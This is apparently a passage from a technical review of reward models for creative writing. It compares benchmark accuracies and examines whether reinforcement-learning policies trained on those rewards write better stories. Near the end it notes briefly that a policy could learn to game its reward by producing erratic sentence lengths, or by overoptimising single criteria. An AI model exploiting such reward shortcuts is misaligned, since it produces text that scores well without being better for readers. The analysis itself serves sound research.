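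The evidence is clearer for safety training. Wolfe describes two methods, Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, in which a model uses a written list of rules to create training data or judge answers. When the rules change, the developer can edit the list instead of collecting new comparisons. Developers still used direct human feedback in 2025, for example in the GPT-4o update.

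Wolfe calls rubric rewards one of the most popular topics in AI research but still a young field. Developers can combine rubric rewards with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

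## Does the method produce better creative writing?

A story with no mistakes can still be dull, so a learned reward can improve stories only if the reward model scores the better of two correct texts higher.

### Can reward models recognise good writing?

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres including poetry, science fiction, advertising and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators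 favoured the same text.

The reported accuracy is 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for language models acting as judges without extra training, and 81.8% for generative reward models. Guessing would give 50%. The 52.7% is an average of four models over both languages, and the 53.9% is an average of 14 judges. But the 81.8% is the score of the best of three generative models on the English pairs alone.

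| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, 7 billion parameters | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork (Llama), 8 billion | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork (Gemma), 27 billion | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen), 7 billion | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen), 14 billion | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
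| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5), 7 billion | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Averaged over both languages, the three generative models scored 64.6%, but the two weaker ones scored only 58%. In English, the best scalar model matched the 14-billion-parameter generative one. All three generative models also belong to the same family, so the experiment provides little evidence about generative reward models in general.

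The scalar average has problems too. It includes AceMath, a reward model for maths, which is a poor choice for judging poems. AceMath's English scores also match those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres. This is unlikely to happen by chance with two unrelated models, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

Ying and colleagues' description of the scalar models and the judges as statistically no better than chance is true only of the averages. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would give a score with a standard error of 1.4 points, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% and the 68.7% of the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, are both far above chance. Lengthy reasoning did not guarantee success, as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%.

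Accuracy varied a lot between genres. The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely on genre-specific tricks, but some of the variation is probably noise. AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is two correct pairs out of 11, and nearly every other score for that genre is also a multiple of one-eleventh.

The researchers also describe the pairs as matched for length, but the match is loose. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts had a standard deviation of 1,802, against 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be similar if the two texts in each pair were about equally long. Instead, they imply that the length differences within pairs have a standard deviation of at least 1,200, so a preference for long or short texts could still affect a model's score.

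### Learning from Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories for one another's prompts. They paired stories for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as the preferred one. They kept only pairs in which the preferred story had at least 25% more upvotes despite being posted later. The longer story had more upvotes in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

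The selection rules mattered more than extra data. A small reward model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. With the timing rule but without the length correction, it reached 70% but usually chose the longer story. Both training sets were at least nine times as large as the final one.

On the test pairs, the best trained scalar model agreed with the Reddit votes 78% of the time. A generative model trained to answer only "A" or "B" did about as well. The best untrained judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Generative models trained to explain their choice first, by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, reached only 72%.

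Fein and colleagues then tested the scalar model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd-workers, from a group of 46 in the United States and Britain, compared each pair. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude's choices did no better than chance.

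This is a weak result for the reward model. The top and bottom of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair, yet agreement was far below 78%. Part of the drop may be because stories by the same language model resemble one another more than stories by different Reddit users do, and because a single reader's choice is noisier than a vote count. But a policy in training also produces many similar stories for one prompt, so the lower figure is the better guide to how the reward model would perform during training.

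### Why the two tests rank the methods differently

WritingPreferenceBench appears to show that generative reward models are much better than scalar ones, while LitBench shows no advantage. The most likely reason for the difference is training data. LitBench trained both types on votes from the same forum that supplied its test, whereas WritingPreferenceBench used existing reward models, none of which had been trained on its annotators' judgements.

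The labels also measure different things. LitBench's upvotes reflect what one community enjoys, and Fein and colleagues found that the winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators scored texts, including slogans and cover letters, for originality and style against written standards. Ying and colleagues criticise LitBench for confusing quality with popularity and timing. The timing rule answers part of that criticism, but the more popular story is still not necessarily better written.

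*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types more directly by training both for the same task. Each reward model received a story's background, characters and outline, and chose between two continuations. On 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter generative model was right 68.3% of the time, and the scalar model of the same size was right 54.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training, scored 60.0% and 62.0%.

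The screenwriters had supplied just over 4,000 training pairs, and Li and colleagues added pairs that several language models had labelled the same way. A generative reward model can use what a language model has already learned about discussing stories, so it may need fewer human comparisons than a scalar one. That would explain why the scalar model caught up on LitBench, which has 43,827 pairs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

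The way a model learns to reason may also matter. Li's generative model reached only 63.1% by imitating Gemini's explanations, and reinforcement learning on the verdicts added the remaining five points. The reasoning model on LitBench had learned by imitation alone. However, *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trained a judge by imitation, and it reached 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above Fein's best scalar model. This judge first writes criteria for the prompt, such as atmosphere for a frightening story or warmth for a greeting card, and then chooses. It also started from a newer language model, so the criteria may not be the only reason for its high score.

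Training on story data can make a reward model much better at judging stories, but the result also depends on the starting model. In another benchmark, from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), reward models had to pick the best of four stories for the same prompt in 1,133 cases. GPT-4o did best among the existing models, at 66.3%. The best existing scalar model, which gives each story a score, reached 49.7%, and several scored below the 25% expected from guessing. *StoryAlign* also introduces StoryReward, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. It picked the best story 75.0% of the time, but the same data gave only 61.4% with a different starting model.

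Xia and colleagues also used StoryReward to pick the best of 16 stories that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators ranked the stories, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases. Better scores on a story benchmark therefore led to better stories, at least when the reward model only had to choose among finished texts.

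### Do policies trained on these rewards write better?

Li and colleagues trained policies with their reward models, as did Wei and colleagues. A third study, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), trained a policy to write short fiction without collecting human preferences. The table compares the main tests in the three studies.

| Study | Baseline | Who judged | Result | Was a supervised model compared? |
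|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The same 72-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate published novels | Human annotators (number not stated), 300 prompts | Won 72.4%, tied 10.1%, lost 17.5% | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | The same 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | A language model trained as a critic | 82.4 points against 77.1 | Not in the main results |
| Motwani and colleagues | The same 4-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | Three professional annotators, 500 comparisons each | Won 70.5% | Not in the main results |

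#### A comparison with a supervised storyteller

Only Li and colleagues tested whether a learned reward improves stories beyond what imitation achieves. They started with a model already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. For the supervised stage, they took about 5,000 excerpts from published novels and used language models to derive a background, an outline and character profiles from each. They trained the model to write the excerpts from these materials. They then trained this model further with GRPO, using the generative reward model to compare each new story with another from the same group.

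Excluding ties, the final policy beat the supervised model in about four out of five comparisons. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59.1% to 25.4%. The supervised model was a respectable baseline because its training examples came from published authors.

Much of the gain seems to come from the quality of the reward model. The policy beat one trained with the scalar reward by 66.8% to 20.9%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds across these comparisons, the scalar-reward policy would beat the supervised model only about 56% of the time, which is roughly what one might expect from a reward model that is right 54% of the time. The two policies also differed in other training details, but when Li and colleagues changed only the reward model, the policy trained with the generative one still won 62.7% of the comparisons.

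The evidence has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues do not say how many annotators compared the stories or whether they had also labelled the reward model's training data. They report no story lengths, so readers cannot correct the win rate for length. The policy also benefited from the screenwriters' judgements, which the supervised model never received. Unlike Wu's comparison with passages from novels, this one therefore did not equalise labelling time.

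The published training procedure also includes imitation, adding the supervised loss to the reinforcement learning loss in every update. Paulus and colleagues combined the losses in a similar way in 2017, with ROUGE as the reward. The result therefore supports combining human examples with a learned reward, but does not show that the reward could replace them.

#### Gains scored by a model

Wei and colleagues skipped supervised training on human-written texts. Their policy plans long pieces before writing them and writes short ones, such as greetings, directly. During training, a text gains 2 points if the judge prefers it to another text from the same group and loses 2 points if not. It also loses 5 points if the policy planned a short piece or failed to plan a long one, and up to 5 more for an unsuitable length.

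The training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a collection of 1,000 writing tasks, by 5.3 points, and smaller models gained more. Most of WritingBench covers practical fields such as finance, law and education, so its literature and art tasks are a better measure of creative writing. On those tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 73.7 to 80.8. On short Chinese greetings, the share of texts rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%.

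These results show that the policy learned to score well with an automatic critic. The critic writes its own criteria for each task before scoring, as the training judge does, and the researchers created some of their training prompts with WritingBench's own method. Given these similarities, a policy could score well without writing anything that readers prefer.

The reward directly trained the models to decide when to plan, although Wei and colleagues also describe this ability as emergent in the larger models. The penalty for planning wrongly was larger than the four-point difference between winning and losing a comparison. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at deciding when to plan rose from 74.5% to 91.4%, while the smallest model's fell from 64.7% to 56.8%, even though its writing scores improved.

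#### A policy that learns from its own judgements

Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. They first checked that the model could recognise better stories than it usually wrote. To do this, they had it compare several of its own stories in pairs and choose one. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single sampled story more than half the time, and this advantage grew with the number of stories. Swamy and colleagues tested the same idea, that judging is easier than writing, on summaries.

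Training uses a rubric and adds one of its criteria every 100 steps, with the newest counting for half the reward. For each criterion, a story's reward is its win rate against seven other stories for the same prompt. The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. Each model kept improving on its own criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to keep the policy from overoptimising the previous one.

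The three annotators preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, compared with 72% for Stiennon's labellers. This higher agreement suggests that the difference between the two systems was fairly easy to see, and it makes the preference hard to dismiss as chance.

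The starting model is a modest baseline, however. In tests judged by GPT-5.2, the original 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family only 12.1% of the time. Training raised this to 40.0%, but the larger model still did better without the training. The starting model could already follow instructions, but the main results include no version of it fine-tuned on good human stories. The results therefore show that the training improves a small model, but not whether it does so more than imitating such stories would.

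Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing stories in pairs. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the full method's stories beat the starting model's 73.9% of the time, against 57.5% for a policy trained on scores from a fixed rubric. Pairwise comparison with all criteria present from the start reached 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually but scoring each story separately reached only 55.7%. On another writing benchmark, pairwise comparison with all criteria present from the start scored slightly higher than the full method (82.0 against 80.9). Adding criteria gradually kept the policy's word choices less predictable, which may reduce the loss of variety that usually follows reinforcement learning.

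Human judgement still influenced the training, since people chose the criteria and the judge's earlier instruction training may well have used human preferences. The annotators' result is close to GPT-5.2's, which is reassuring, but both come from comparing pairs of model-written stories.

### Rewarding stories for resembling human ones

Model judges seem much less reliable when a person wrote the best story. In 509 of the cases in *StoryAlign*, the right answer was a Reddit user's story and language models wrote the three alternatives. In the other 624, language models wrote all four. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse in the cases with a human story. An automatic marking method from another benchmark picked the right story 94% of the time when models wrote all the stories, but only 54% when the best one was human.

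If that is right, a policy trained on such judgements learns to write fluent model prose and gets little reward for writing more like good authors. But Xia and colleagues' labelling exaggerates the gap. They assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm it. They dropped the 91 of 600 cases that annotators marked as uncertain and kept the human story as the winner in the rest. Annotators who ranked the four stories without being told which one to check might have chosen differently. For many of the model-written sets, the ranking began as a vote among four language models, so other models would naturally agree with it.

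Xia and colleagues first tried to learn the reward directly from human stories. They paired each human story with a model's story for the same prompt and always labelled the human one as preferred, so no labeller had to compare them. The resulting reward model picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. They suspect that it had learned superficial differences between human and model text instead of quality.

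The reward model's training formula explains why this is likely. Let $p_H$ be the distribution of human stories and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model that writes the rejected ones. With unlimited data and perfect training, Bradley and Terry's loss leads to the score

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_H(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

This measures how much more likely a person is than the model to write the story. Putting it into the formula for the ideal policy gives

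$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_H(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the starting model's probabilities cancel and the ideal policy writes exactly as the human authors do. With a smaller $\beta$, it exaggerates the differences between human stories and the starting model's. Suppose the only difference the reward model has learned is that 20% of human stories open with a one-word sentence, compared with 10% of the starting model's. The ideal policy then opens 20% of its stories this way with $\beta = 1$, 36% with $\beta = 0.5$, and practically all of them with $\beta = 0.05$, without making the stories any better.

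To remove such clues, Xia and colleagues had language models write both stories in many of their training pairs. In about 10,000 pairs, two models continue the same opening, but only one is given the human author's continuation, and its version is labeled as better. In another 30,000, the preferred text is a human story and the rejected one is a copy that a language model has deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending. Because most of the wording can stay the same, the reward model has to detect the damage. These rewritten pairs were the most useful of the three kinds of human-based pairs they tested. Replacing them with ordinary model-written pairs lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%.

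The repair was incomplete. Human writers mix very short and very long sentences more than language models do, and the stories StoryReward chose varied even more in sentence length than the benchmark's correct answers. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be using this variation as a substitute for quality. They used the model only to choose among finished stories, but a policy trained on its scores could learn to produce erratic sentence lengths.

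The opposite failure occurs when the reward model cannot tell expert stories from fluent imitations. At best, it gives both the same score, and the ideal policy is then identical to the starting model, however much better the expert stories are. Actual training may make the model worse, because GRPO enlarges small random errors in the scores. A developer can detect this problem before training a policy by checking whether the reward model's accuracy stays near 50% on unseen pairs of expert and model stories.
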